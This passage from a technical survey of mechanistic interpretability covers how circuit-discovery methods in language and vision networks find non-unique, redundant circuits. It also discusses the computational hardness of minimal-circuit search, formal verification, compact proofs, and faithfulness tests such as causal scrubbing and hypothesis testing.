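| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8% to 99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3% to 31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

All three edges look irrelevant when judged one at a time. The result is puzzling because cutting a chain in one place should already stop anything from passing along it. A second cut should matter only through other routes that the edges affect, and it's not obvious why those would be so important. An independent replication would be useful.

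Whether the three edges are essential also depends on what counts as one task. When Chen, Jin and colleagues removed all three from the circuits they had already found, average accuracy fell to 52.3%. They then searched for new circuits without the three edges and found none with accuracy above 80%. Half of the prompt templates mention Mary before John, and the others mention John first. But when the researchers searched for a separate circuit for each order, they found accurate ones that used none of the three edges.

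### Do different circuits carry out different computations?

Two circuits can have different edges and still compute the same thing. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, using five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The task was to copy a word from earlier in the prompt, so after A B C D … A B C, the model should predict D. They sampled circuits rather than enumerating them, since the largest models have 80,581 edges. In each model, they ran ACDC three times on words from each of four frequency ranges and three times on a mixture, which produced 75 circuits in total.

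In the largest model, two circuits for the same word-frequency range shared 38.5% of their edges on average, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different ranges, so most of the variation came from the search rather than from word frequency. The variation had little effect on performance. When a circuit was tested on prompts from another run in the same range, its accuracy stayed within about 2% of the original on average.

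Some edges appeared in the circuits for only one frequency range but were useful for copying in general. Adding these edges to the ones common to all five conditions improved accuracy on the other ranges 81% to 97% as much as on the edges' own range. In every model except the smallest, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

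To check whether the tests could detect a real difference in mechanism, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy a word from the prompt or recall an answer from a memorised table, depending on the first token. Ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In those models, edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

A circuit could perform well on another circuit's prompts without doing the same computation, because two different mechanisms could both copy words correctly. The large shared core is stronger evidence that the computation is the same, but the experiments can't rule out differences at particular token positions or between features within a component.

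Mahale, by contrast, reported that the circuits in his study of analysts' choices were not functionally interchangeable. The two findings are compatible because Mahale varied the search method, metric, replacement values and other settings, whereas Bayat Makou and colleagues kept the method fixed and mainly varied the input words.

Results from Chen, Jin and colleagues show how much those settings can matter. They ran ACDC several times on the Mary-and-John task, changing the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. Of the edges found in any run, 29% appeared in every run when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts, compared with 4% when they were zeros. With another method, which learns which edges to keep, the least similar pair of circuits shared 34% of their edges when training required them to match the model's full output, but 6% when they only had to get the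 task right. This is probably because fewer circuits can meet the stricter requirement.

Some differences between circuits do reflect different mechanisms. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports tests on 136 pairs of variants of the same task, across four tasks and three models. A circuit found on one variant also worked on the other in fewer than half of the pairs. For some pairs of Mary-and-John variants, neither circuit could explain the model's behaviour on the other variant's prompts. Comparing edges alone would not distinguish these circuits from the copying circuits, which also had different edges but worked on one another's prompts.

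### Does "the circuit" exist?

Finding a second sufficient set shows that the first isn't unique, so neither is *the* circuit, but it doesn't refute the evidence for the first. In the toy network, A and B are both causes by Richard Wright's test, although either could replace the other. A more accurate description of the circuit would be "A or B, together with C".

Keeping only the components that the alternatives share can lose much of the behaviour. The sets {A, C} and {B, C} both give M = 1.5, but C, the only component they share, gives 0.5 on its own. Similarly, in the copying circuits in Pythia-1.4B, the edges that appeared in all five conditions recovered only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy, while those that appeared in three or more recovered at least 99%.

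Even the smallest circuit isn't always unique. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which two components, A and B, both copy an input X, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. Either component alone reproduces the output, so there are two smallest circuits.

The example does have a unique answer if the circuit must also respond to interventions as the full network does. Suppose X is 1 and a researcher switches A off. The full network still outputs 1 because B is on, but a circuit with only A now outputs 0. A circuit with only B fails in the same way when she switches B off instead. Only the circuit with both components matches the network every time. Even a single ablation that leaves the network's output unchanged is useful, because it rules out circuits whose output would change. In larger networks, redundant routes may operate only on some inputs, and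 choosing interventions that would settle the question is an open problem.

Another reply is that an explanation doesn't need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view on which an explanation is good enough if it helps people predict or control the network, even if other explanations would work equally well. Someone who wants a model to answer "Simba" can use any of the subsets that flip its answer. Similarly, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics are different formulations of the same physical theory and make the same predictions.

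The comparison with physics holds only if the alternative explanations make the same predictions about everything that matters for their intended use. Two circuits, A and B, can give the same answers on every prompt but imply different results when someone changes the network. If A is the whole explanation, removing A should stop the behaviour, but if B is, removing A should do nothing. A researcher who only wants to predict the intact network's answers can use either explanation, but one who plans to remove A has to know which prediction is right.

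## How costly is exhaustive search, and can proof replace it?

The direct way to find out how a network responds to every possible removal is to try them all. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLPs, for a total of 156 components. The table shows how many sets of these components there are of each size, and how long testing them all on one prompt would take at 100 tests per second.

| Components removed together | Number of sets | Time |
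|---|---|---|
| 1 | 156 | 2 seconds |
| 2 | 12,090 | 2 minutes |
| 3 | 620,620 | 1.7 hours |
| 4 | 23,738,715 | 2.7 days |
| 6 | about 18 billion | 5.8 years |
| Any number | about 9 × 10⁴⁶ | 3 × 10³⁷ years |

Testing all pairs and triples is feasible and would expose simple redundancy like that of A and B in the toy network. But redundant groups can be larger, like the three name movers and eight backups in the Mary-and-John circuit, and there are about 2 × 10¹⁶ sets of eleven components. The count is far higher for finer components such as edges. The graph that ACDC searches in GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges, so the number of possible subsets has more than 9,600 digits.

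A search can still be fast when the number of candidates is huge. There are about 10¹⁵⁸ ways to order a list of 100 names, yet a computer can alphabetise the list almost instantly, without considering most of those orderings. How long it takes to find a circuit therefore depends on whether a similar shortcut exists.

### Questions with no known shortcut

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, looked for faster alternatives to exhaustive search in multi-layer perceptrons, treating each neuron as a component. They classified questions about circuits by how fast the worst-case computation grows with network size.

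Suppose a researcher wants a circuit of at most 20 neurons that gives the same output as the whole network on one particular input. She can easily check a proposed circuit by running the circuit and the network once each. But finding one is an NP-complete problem, which means it belongs to a family of problems whose answers are quick to check but which nobody knows how to solve quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no quick method exists.

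The table gives results for several questions about a single input. "Intractable" means that, if this belief is right, no method is fast on every network.

| Question | Worst case |
|---|---|
| Is there a circuit of at most *u* neurons that gives the network's output by itself? | Intractable |
| Is there a set of at most *u* neurons whose removal changes the output? | Intractable |
| Is there a set of at most *k* neurons that overlaps every sufficient circuit? | Intractable |
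| How many sufficient circuits are there? | Intractable |
| Can one remove any *k* neurons from a given group without changing the output? | Manageable if the group is small |
| Which neurons are active on one list of inputs and inactive on another? | Cheap |
| What is one sufficient circuit, and one neuron it cannot lose? | Cheap |

The fourth question matters for judging whether a circuit is unique, because if counting the sufficient circuits is intractable, a researcher who has found one generally has no quick way to learn how many others there are.

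Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help with the first three questions. For example, Adolfi and colleagues prove that no fast method can guarantee a sufficient circuit within some fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one as close to the smallest size, in percentage terms, as the researcher likes. They also rule out fast methods that give the right answer with high probability, or on all but a few networks. Restricting the question to shallow networks or very small circuits doesn't help either.

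A circuit that matches the network on a test set may still fail on other inputs. Finding one that matches on every possible input is an even harder kind of problem, because just checking a proposed circuit may require a search through the inputs. For a single input, one can translate the problem into satisfiability, a standard logic problem that existing programs often solve well in practice. That translation isn't available for the version that covers all inputs.

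The fifth question is manageable because the number of runs grows exponentially with the size of the group but doesn't depend on the size of the network. Yavuz's tests of 12 neurons took 4,096 runs per question, and would have taken the same number in a network of any size.

The last question in the table can be answered by binary search. If the components are removed one at a time from the top of a list, the network works at the start and fails by the end, so some single removal must turn a working circuit into a failing one. To find such a removal, the researcher removes the first half of the list, checks whether the rest still works, and keeps halving the interval in which the change must occur. For 156 components this takes eight tests. The result is a working circuit and one component it needs, but any number of its other components may be unnecessary.

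Adolfi and colleagues argue that because ACDC removes one component at a time and finishes quickly, it is unlikely to solve the intractable problems and is better suited to this weaker one. They suggest this is why automated searches often return circuits with unnecessary parts, or circuits that stop matching the network on new inputs.

These are all worst-case results, and trained networks might have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the mixed record of existing search methods is evidence against it. Their proofs cover multi-layer perceptrons, which transformers contain, so the results also bear on searches for circuits of individual neurons in language models.

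### Four kinds of minimal circuit

The "minimal" circuit that a search reports can be minimal in several senses. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) distinguishes four of them using a network with six components and two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each 0 or 1.

| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| v₁ | x₂ |
| v₂ and v₃ | x₁ |
| v₄ and v₅ | x₁ XOR x₂ |
| v₆ | 0 |

The network combines the six values with XOR, which gives 1 exactly when an odd number of its inputs are 1. Equal values cancel, so v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, and the output is always x₂. Here, a circuit is faithful if it outputs x₂ on all four possible inputs when every component outside it is set to zero.

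| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one component whose removal breaks it | All six |
| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any one or more components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | v₁ |

(Hadad and colleagues use v₁ to v₅ as their quasi-minimal example and describe it as meeting no stricter standard. But removing any one of those five changes the output, so that circuit is locally minimal too.)

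Each requirement is stricter than the one above it. Removing any single component from the circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃ makes it unfaithful, but removing v₂ and v₃ together does not, because they cancel. The circuit of v₂ and v₄ computes x₁ XOR x₁ XOR x₂, which equals x₂, and neither component can do this alone. It is still twice the size of the smallest faithful circuit, which contains only v₁ and so shares no component with it.

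On this network, greedy removal, the procedure behind ACDC, can drop v₆, but every further single removal breaks the circuit. It therefore ends with five components in whatever order it tries them, although one would have been enough. A more thorough version repeats its pass through the list until a full pass removes nothing. This guarantees a locally minimal circuit and takes up to 12,246 tests for 156 components, but it would stop at the same five.

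Hadad and colleagues prove that greedy removal fails like this on infinitely many networks. Their construction is artificial because it adds pairs of components that cancel exactly, but partial cancellation does occur in language models, for example between the name movers and negative name movers in GPT-2 small.

### A test that larger circuits cannot fail

Greedy removal gets stuck because adding a component can turn a faithful circuit into an unfaithful one. In the example, v₁ alone passes the test, but v₁ with v₂ fails. A criterion is monotonic if, whenever a circuit passes, every larger circuit that contains it also passes.

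With a monotonic criterion, one pass of greedy removal guarantees a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the search ends with circuit C, and some smaller circuit inside C also passes. Let c be a component of C that is not in the smaller circuit. The search kept c because the circuit it was testing failed when c was removed. But that circuit without c still contained every other member of C, including the whole of the smaller circuit. Under a monotonic criterion, any circuit that contains a passing circuit also passes, so removing c could not have caused a failure. This contradiction shows that no smaller circuit inside C can pass.

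Testing single removals is then enough to cover every subset of C. GPT-2 small has 156 components, so this takes 156 tests. It doesn't cover circuits outside C, which might be smaller, and each test may take much more compute than an ordinary ablation.

A criterion that sets the complement to zero is usually not monotonic. Hadad and colleagues obtain one that is by testing the circuit over two sets of inputs. One set, Z, contains the inputs on which the circuit must match the network. The other, Z′, supplies the replacement values. The circuit passes if

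| output of the circuit on z, with its complement as on z′ − output of the network on z | ≤ δ

for every z in Z and every z′ in Z′, where δ is a tolerance that the researcher chooses. This criterion is monotonic under two conditions:

1. Z′ contains every input in Z.
2. Activations can be mixed freely. If one input in Z′ gives some components certain values, and another input gives the remaining components certain values, then there is an input in Z′ that produces both sets of values at once.

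A component outside the circuit can take any of its replacement values, while a component inside takes only the value it computes. Under the two conditions, that computed value was already one of the replacement values, and the smaller circuit has passed with it in combination with every setting of the other components. Adding a component to the circuit therefore only removes cases from the test.

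The XOR network violates the second condition, because no input gives v₂ and v₃ different values. If all the replacement values come from one other input, v₂ and v₃ still cancel, so v₁ passes alone. Adding v₂ to the circuit breaks the match, because v₂ then follows the original input while v₃ follows the other one. If the researcher instead lets whichever of v₁ to v₅ are outside the circuit take the values 0 and 1 independently, the criterion becomes monotonic. But v₁ no longer passes alone, because changing any one of the others flips the output. The smallest circuit that passes is v₁ to v₅, which is also where greedy removal stopped.

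So a search that uses a monotonic criterion may still not find the small circuit that greedy removal missed, because that circuit may fail the criterion by depending too much on the state of the rest of the network. The six-piece circuit for "The princess lost" failed the adversarial test for this reason.

The second condition is strict. The two neurons whose values lie on a circle violate it, because taking each neuron's value from a different input can give a point off the circle. Neurons in trained networks often depend on one another in such ways, and Hadad and colleagues do not report checking whether theirs meet the condition. The mathematical guarantee is sound, but it applies to a particular network only if that network meets the condition.

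### Blocking sets

A subset-minimal circuit may still be larger than necessary. Hadad and colleagues use blocking sets to find the smallest circuit without listing every candidate. Under a monotonic criterion, a blocking set is any set of components whose removal makes the full network fail that criterion.

A faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set. If it shared no members with one of them, the network without that set would still include the whole circuit and so would have to pass. Conversely, any collection that contains a member of every blocking set is faithful. The smallest faithful circuit is therefore the smallest such collection, called a minimum hitting set.

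The toy network, with M = min(1, A + B) + 0.5 × C, shows how the search works. A circuit passes if M stays at 1.5 when every other component is off. This criterion is monotonic because switching on a component never lowers M.

1. Remove each component separately. Only removing C makes the network fail, so {C} is a blocking set.
2. The smallest collection that overlaps {C} is C itself. Test it as a circuit. It gives 0.5, so it fails.
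3. Remove pairs that don't include C. Removing A and B makes the network fail, so {A, B} is a second blocking set.
4. The smallest collections that overlap both are {A, C} and {B, C}. Each gives 1.5, so both pass and nothing smaller can.

The blocking set {A, B} also shows that A and B can replace each other, which a single circuit would not show. The search tests smaller sets first, so it would take much longer to find a group of eleven redundant heads.

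Finding a minimum hitting set is NP-complete, but existing programs often solve it quickly. The method is also useful if the researcher stops early. If the smallest collection that overlaps every blocking set found so far has seven members, no faithful circuit can have fewer than seven. If greedy removal has already produced a circuit of seven, the researcher has proved that it is as small as possible without examining the alternatives.

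### Certifying a circuit over a continuous range

It is impossible to test a criterion for every z and z′ by running the network, because pixel values can vary continuously. Hadad and colleagues instead use neural network verification, a technique for proving that a network's output stays within stated limits for every input in a region. The program they use, α,β-CROWN, calculates bounds on each layer's values and uses them to calculate the bounds for the next layer. If the final bounds are too loose to settle the question, it divides the problem into smaller cases and tries again.

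To compare a circuit with its network, the researchers join the two into one network that takes a single input and outputs both sets of logits. The program then tries to prove that the two sets never differ by more than the tolerance.

The first experiment searched for circuits in four image networks. For each circuit, the researchers took three test images and removed components greedily, setting everything outside the circuit to zero. One version, sampling, checked only that the circuit matched the full network on those three images. The other removed a component only after proving that the circuit would still match on every image made by changing each pixel of one of the three by no more than a small fixed amount. For CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs, these changes were almost invisible.

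| Network's task | Components | Sampled circuits that were robust | Average time, sampling | Average time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 72 filters | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| MNIST handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 48 filters | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet runway images | 8 filters | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

All of the certified circuits were robust by construction. The sampled circuits' failure rate and the small increase in size needed to avoid failure are more informative. Certified circuits averaged 19.2 filters on CIFAR-10, compared with 16.5 for sampled ones, and 15.8 neurons on MNIST, compared with 12.6. But each certified CIFAR-10 circuit took about 50 minutes to find, roughly 13,000 times as long as a sampled one.

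On CIFAR-10 and MNIST, a circuit fails if its logit for the right class differs from the network's by more than 2 on some nearby image, even if it still gives the right answer. When the MNIST circuits instead had to keep at least half of the original margin between the top two classes, 73% of the sampled circuits were robust. The percentage of robust circuits also depends on how far the nearby image can be from the original. For MNIST it fell from 46% at a distance of 0.005 to zero at 0.05. The certified circuits at 0.05 contained almost 29 of the 31 neurons, so they no longer located the behaviour in any particular part of the network.

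A second experiment kept the images fixed and varied the replacement values, allowing any activations that nearby images could produce. On CIFAR-10, circuits found by replacing activations with zeros passed this test in 46.4% of cases, and those found with means passed in 33.3%. These figures exclude the 31% of cases in which the verification program timed out. The certified MNIST circuits were smaller than those found with zeros (17.0 neurons against 20.0), probably because activations from a similar image disturb the network less than zeros do.

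Neither experiment used the monotonic criterion, which requires both kinds of variation at once. Hadad and colleagues tested that criterion only on the MNIST network, with 50 single images, and searched for blocking sets of up to three neurons. The search took thousands of proofs per image. In some cases the circuit from greedy removal was the same size as the lower bound from the blocking sets, which proves that no smaller circuit would have passed.

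These four vision networks are small. The MNIST network has 10,479 parameters, and the largest network has 72 filters to choose among. Verification programs can now handle some image networks with millions of parameters, but transformers remain difficult. Finding each circuit also requires a separate proof for every component the search tries to remove.

### Proofs that use an explanation

Verification programs generally treat the network as a set of equations and don't use information about what its parts do. A researcher who understands the mechanism may be able to write a much shorter proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on transformers trained to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63.

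Each transformer had one attention head and no MLPs. The researchers trained 151 of them from different random seeds, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. They examined one closely and found that its head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to, then confirmed this mechanism in the others. Raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives, relative to the others, by about 3.4. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference.

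The goal was to prove a lower bound on accuracy, such as "this network is right on at least 95% of all sequences". The obvious proof is to run the network on all 64⁴ sequences, nearly 17 million, which gives the exact accuracy. A shorter proof uses the mechanism to avoid most of those runs. Because order hardly matters and the head mainly compares sizes, the proof only needs to check sequences that contain at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). A pen-and-paper argument then extends the result to the remaining sequences.

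A proof must still account for whatever the explanation ignores, such as the small effects of word order. Setting the order-dependent part of the attention calculation to zero left the average accuracy practically unchanged, and an ordinary ablation study would stop there. A proof can't assume that these effects are harmless, so it gives them the values that would do the most damage, which Gross and colleagues call a pessimal ablation. A wrong or incomplete explanation therefore weakens the guarantee but never makes it false.

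They wrote 102 versions of the proof, which use the explanation to different degrees. The table shows the average results for some of them. A proof's length is the number of arithmetic operations it requires.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check sequences of up to three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% |
| Use more of the mechanism to check fewer cases | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
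| Also simplify two of the network's matrices | 2²¹ | 61.0% |
| The same, with a cruder bound on what the simplification leaves out | 2²² | 0.0003% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and the bound it proves is less than five percentage points lower. Its advantage grows with sequence length. Going from four numbers to five would multiply the first proof's work by 80 and the second's by about 1.6.

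The shorter proofs guarantee much less, even though the networks are equally accurate in every row. The gap between 70% and 99.92% comes from what the explanation leaves out. Gross and colleagues found that proofs which used more of the mechanism were shorter, and they report suggestive evidence that more faithful explanations gave better guarantees for the same length. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats the proofs as a way to grade explanations. It also cites follow-up work, including a study by Wu, Jaburi and colleagues of networks trained on group operations, a family of mathematical rules that includes adding hours on a clock.

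A good grade doesn't make an explanation unique, since a different account of the same network might support an equally short proof. But the proof's guarantee covers every input and doesn't depend on having tried the right ablations.

The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger networks is that small unexplained errors accumulate. The errors may nearly cancel in practice, but a proof that doesn't account for how they are related has to allow for all of them adding up in the same direction, which can leave no guarantee at all. The researcher can either explain more of the network to find out why the errors cancel, or check the cases one by one, which makes the proof long again. In a deeper network, each layer's errors also pass through the next layer, so the worst case grows with depth. Gross and colleagues already had this problem with a single attention head, where it reduced the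 guarantees from some of their shortest proofs to nearly zero.

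## Can a circuit be tested without listing the alternatives?

A researcher who cannot try every subset of components or prove a bound can still test a circuit by treating everything outside it as a single unit. The usual test of faithfulness does this by replacing all the outside components at once, which takes one experiment however many there are.

For the Mary-and-John task, Wang and colleagues replaced each attention head outside their circuit with its average output over sentences containing three unrelated names. Averages over ordinary task sentences would still have carried the information that a name is repeated, because every task sentence repeats one. They also averaged separately for each sentence template, because the same token position can hold a verb in one template and a conjunction in another.

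If the behaviour survives, the circuit is sufficient on those prompts with those replacement values. The researcher doesn't need to know what the complement's parts do or how they interact. But she has tested only one of the complement's possible states, so the circuit might fail with other replacement values, as the six-piece circuit for "The princess lost" did. The test can also miss contributors outside the circuit that cancel each other, or that duplicate or back up the circuit's members.

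A comparison by Wang and colleagues shows how little replacing the complement can reveal about omissions. Their 26-head circuit fell short of the full model's logit difference of 3.56 by 0.46. A naive circuit with half as many heads came within 0.1 of the full model. It therefore scores better on this test, even though it leaves out all the backup and negative name movers, which are known to contribute.

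### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria to catch such omissions. F(X) is the average logit difference when only the components in X are active and the rest have replacement values. N is the set of all components, S is the circuit, and X∖K means X without the members of K.

1. Faithfulness: |F(N) − F(S)| is small.
2. Completeness: |F(N∖K) − F(S∖K)| is small for every subset K of S.
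3. Minimality: for every component v in S, there is some subset K of the other members of S for which |F(S∖K) − F(S∖(K ∪ {v}))| is large.

Completeness requires the circuit and the network to respond in the same way when the same components are removed. In the toy network, where M = min(1, A + B) + 0.5 × C, let the circuit S contain A and C. Without A, the circuit has only C and gives 0.5, while the network still has B and C and gives 1.5. The difference of 1 shows that the circuit is missing a component, even though it was perfectly faithful before A was removed.

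The minimality criterion is usefully lenient because it allows a circuit to include both A and B. Removing A from the complete toy network changes nothing, so a stricter rule would reject A as unnecessary. This criterion requires only that A matter once B is removed.

However, completeness compares only two states of the components outside the circuit, all intact and all replaced. If two of these components always cancel each other exactly, the scores match for every K and the criterion detects neither.

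It also takes a long time to check. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, and testing them all on a single prompt would take eight days at 100 subsets per second. Wang and colleagues therefore sampled K in three ways: ten random subsets, each of the circuit's groups of heads, and ten subsets that a greedy search built one component at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible. The random subsets and the groups all gave small mismatches, but the greedy search found mismatches of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference. Most of the sets it found mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not explain them.

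So the circuit is not complete, although random sampling alone would have suggested that it was. But random subsets were enough to show that the naive circuit was incomplete, so they can at least distinguish a bad circuit from a better one.

The minimality results were more favourable. For every head, the researchers found some set K for which removing the head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value. This suggests that every head has some role, but 1% is a low threshold.

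### What 300 random subsets can show

Suppose a researcher tests a circuit on 300 randomly chosen subsets and it passes every time. If a fraction p of all subsets would make it fail, the chance of 300 passes in a row is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

For p = 1%, this is 4.9%. She can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of subsets fail. If n subsets pass and none fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3 ÷ n. The ten random subsets in the Mary-and-John study could have ruled out only failure rates above 26%.

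The bound on the failure rate doesn't depend on how many subsets there are, which makes sampling attractive for large networks, but the number of failures it allows grows with the number of subsets. A 1% bound allows up to 41 failures among the 4,096 subsets of 12 components, and about 2 × 10⁴¹ among the subsets of GPT-2 small's 144 heads.

Those failures may be the ones that matter. Suppose a behaviour breaks only when eleven interchangeable heads are all off. If each head is on or off with equal probability, about one random subset in 2,048 switches off all eleven, and 300 samples would miss the failure 86% of the time. Someone who deliberately removes the eleven heads will find it at once. The bound describes subsets drawn the same way as the sample, but an adversary or an engineer editing the network doesn't choose subsets at random.

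Drawing more samples lowers the bound slowly, and reaching one in a million would take about three million passes. A directed search is usually a better use of the same compute, though it gives no such bound.

### Testing what the components compute

All of these tests concern which components belong to the circuit. Researchers usually also propose an explanation of what those components do, and further predictions follow from it.

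If GPT-2 small finds the right name by excluding the one that occurs twice, then repeating "Mary", the correct answer, as well should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the two clauses. The model then gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" 23% of the time. This happened only 0.4% of the time when the extra sentence mentioned John instead, so the added length was not the cause. They concede that someone could have thought of this attack without knowing the circuit.

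*Causal scrubbing* turns this kind of prediction into a general procedure. If a component computes only one feature of the input, swapping in its activation from any other input with the same value of that feature should not impair the behaviour. The method makes as many of these swaps as the hypothesis permits, all in the same run.

Take a network that reads three numbers and outputs "yes" if the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis is that one component checks the first number, another checks the second, a third combines the two results, and everything else is irrelevant. Scrubbing works backwards from the output:

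1. Pick a reference input at random, such as (5, 6, 7), for which the right answer is "yes".
2. For the combining component, draw another input with the same answer, such as (8, 0, 4).
3. For each component that feeds it, draw an input that agrees with (8, 0, 4) on the relevant check. The first checker could use (9, 1, 1), because 9 is also greater than 3. The second could use (2, 1, 6), because neither 0 nor 1 is greater than 3.
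4. Wherever the hypothesis treats a component or connection as irrelevant, use the activation from a random input.
5. Compute the output and score it against the right answer for the reference input. Repeat with many reference inputs and compare the average with the intact network's.

Ordinary resampling is a special case in which the hypothesis is only that a certain component doesn't matter. Scrubbing is stricter than replacing everything outside the circuit because it also tests the components inside the circuit, letting each pass on only the information that the hypothesis assigns to it.

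The Redwood researchers tried the method on a small transformer that checks whether brackets are balanced. They scored each explanation on a scale where 100% is the original model's loss and 0% is the loss with shuffled labels. Two partial accounts of how the important heads work scored 88% and 84%. The combined account scored 72%, in a test that mixed activations from up to 51 inputs in a single run. For induction heads in a two-layer language model, the textbook explanation scored only 35%. The researchers raised this to 86% by letting information flow through additional routes, for instance by allowing the heads to match three consecutive tokens instead of one.

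### Errors that cancel

A bad hypothesis can still get a good score. The score is an average, so swaps that make the model better on some inputs can offset swaps that make it worse on others. If the loss is 1 on each of two inputs, and scrubbing changes it to 0.5 on one and 1.5 on the other, the average is still 1 and the hypothesis seems to explain everything. Comparing the outputs input by input would reveal this particular failure.

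*Causal scrubbing* describes two less obvious ways this can happen. First, a hypothesis may leave out components that suppress the behaviour, such as the negative name movers. Scrubbing them improves performance, and the gain can hide the loss from scrubbing a useful component that the hypothesis also omits. Second, swapping two activations independently can remove harmful noise. Suppose two components each add an error of +1 or −1 to the output, and the errors always have the same sign. The total error is +2 or −2, with a variance of 4. If the two activations come from different inputs, the errors sometimes cancel and the variance falls to 2. The scrubbed model is then less noisy than the real one because the hypothesis ignored the correlation.

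One proposal is to let an adversary add detail to a hypothesis wherever that would change its score most. The hypothesis would then have to account for the components and correlations it had left out.

Even without cancellation, scrubbing can't show which of two features a component detects if the two always occur together in the data, because both permit the same swaps.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's creators, wrote in a comment on *Causal scrubbing* that its main contribution had been negative results about interpretability, which led the team to give up that research a few months later. He thinks few people adopted the method partly because it makes their explanations look bad. Another commenter reported that explanations of small networks trained on modular arithmetic had held up quite well under it. The method has therefore supported some explanations as well as rejecting others,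 but those it has supported are mostly of toy models.

### Is the circuit better than chance?

A circuit that recovers 87% of the logit difference sounds good, but the number means little without knowing what a random circuit would recover. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, built a set of statistical tests for this and related questions. Three of them are strict:

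- Equivalence: the circuit and the full network should be about equally likely to outperform each other on a random prompt. With the tolerance the researchers used, the circuit must win between 40% and 60% of the time.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's score on a prompt should be statistically independent of the full network's score. Otherwise some information about the task may remain outside the circuit.
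- Minimality: removing any edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an edge that doesn't belong there. To get such edges for comparison, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed one edge from each.

They applied the tests to two circuits compiled from known programs and four that earlier researchers had found in trained transformers.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
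|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence, small model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation, small model | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary-and-John, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year, GPT-2 small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The compiled circuits can be used to check the tests themselves, since their correct answers are known. The failures in GPT-2 small are partly due to unnecessary edges. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges from the Mary-and-John circuit and about 50% from the years circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

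A pass is weaker evidence than a fail, because the equivalence and independence tests assume that the circuit is ideal unless the data contradict that. A flawed circuit could therefore pass if there are too few prompts, and the researchers did not measure how often this would happen. The independence test can also be too strict, since with a very large number of prompts it will eventually fail a circuit for even a trivial dependence. The equivalence test counts how often the circuit beats the network but ignores the margin, so a circuit that wins by a lot on half the prompts and loses by a lot on the rest would pass.

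### Random circuits as a control

Shi and colleagues also compared the circuits with random ones. They built each random circuit from paths that run from the input to the output, because a random collection of edges might not connect the two. They tested whether the proposed circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of random circuits. With a sample of 100 random circuits, it has to beat at least 96 to pass at the usual 5% significance level.

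The basic control uses random circuits of the same size as the proposed one, because a larger random circuit may do well simply by containing it. Larger random circuits therefore give a harder test. The two GPT-2 small circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, so they are clearly not arbitrary, even if they have flaws.

The removal test was less informative. Removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing random edges from its complement. But when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts, removing either of the two GPT-2 small circuits did more damage than removing every component in the model. This odd result disappeared when the replacement values were zeros. Shi and colleagues conclude that a circuit can't be judged only by the damage its removal causes.

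Like Yavuz's random neurons, random circuits control for which components the researcher chose but not for the replacement value.

### Correcting for many tests

A search through many components will flag some by chance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. Each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads then needs a p-value of at most 0.05 ÷ 144, or about 0.00035, and the chance of even one false alarm is at most 5%. For the 32,000 edges that ACDC searches, the threshold is about 0.0000016.

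The correction also makes the test miss more real effects. A head with a real effect and a p-value of 0.001 would fail the corrected test. This is a serious problem if the aim is to leave nothing out, because the correction only protects against listing components that do nothing.

Correcting for multiple tests protects against different errors depending on how the researcher sets up the test. Shi and colleagues' minimality test assumes that each edge is needed, and a significant result means that it is not. Correcting for many edges therefore makes surplus edges harder to find and the test easier for the circuit to pass, though the Mary-and-John circuit still failed.

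### Would new prompts give the same circuit?

The circuit a search finds also depends on which prompts it uses. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat each edge's effect as varying from prompt to prompt, and a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts.

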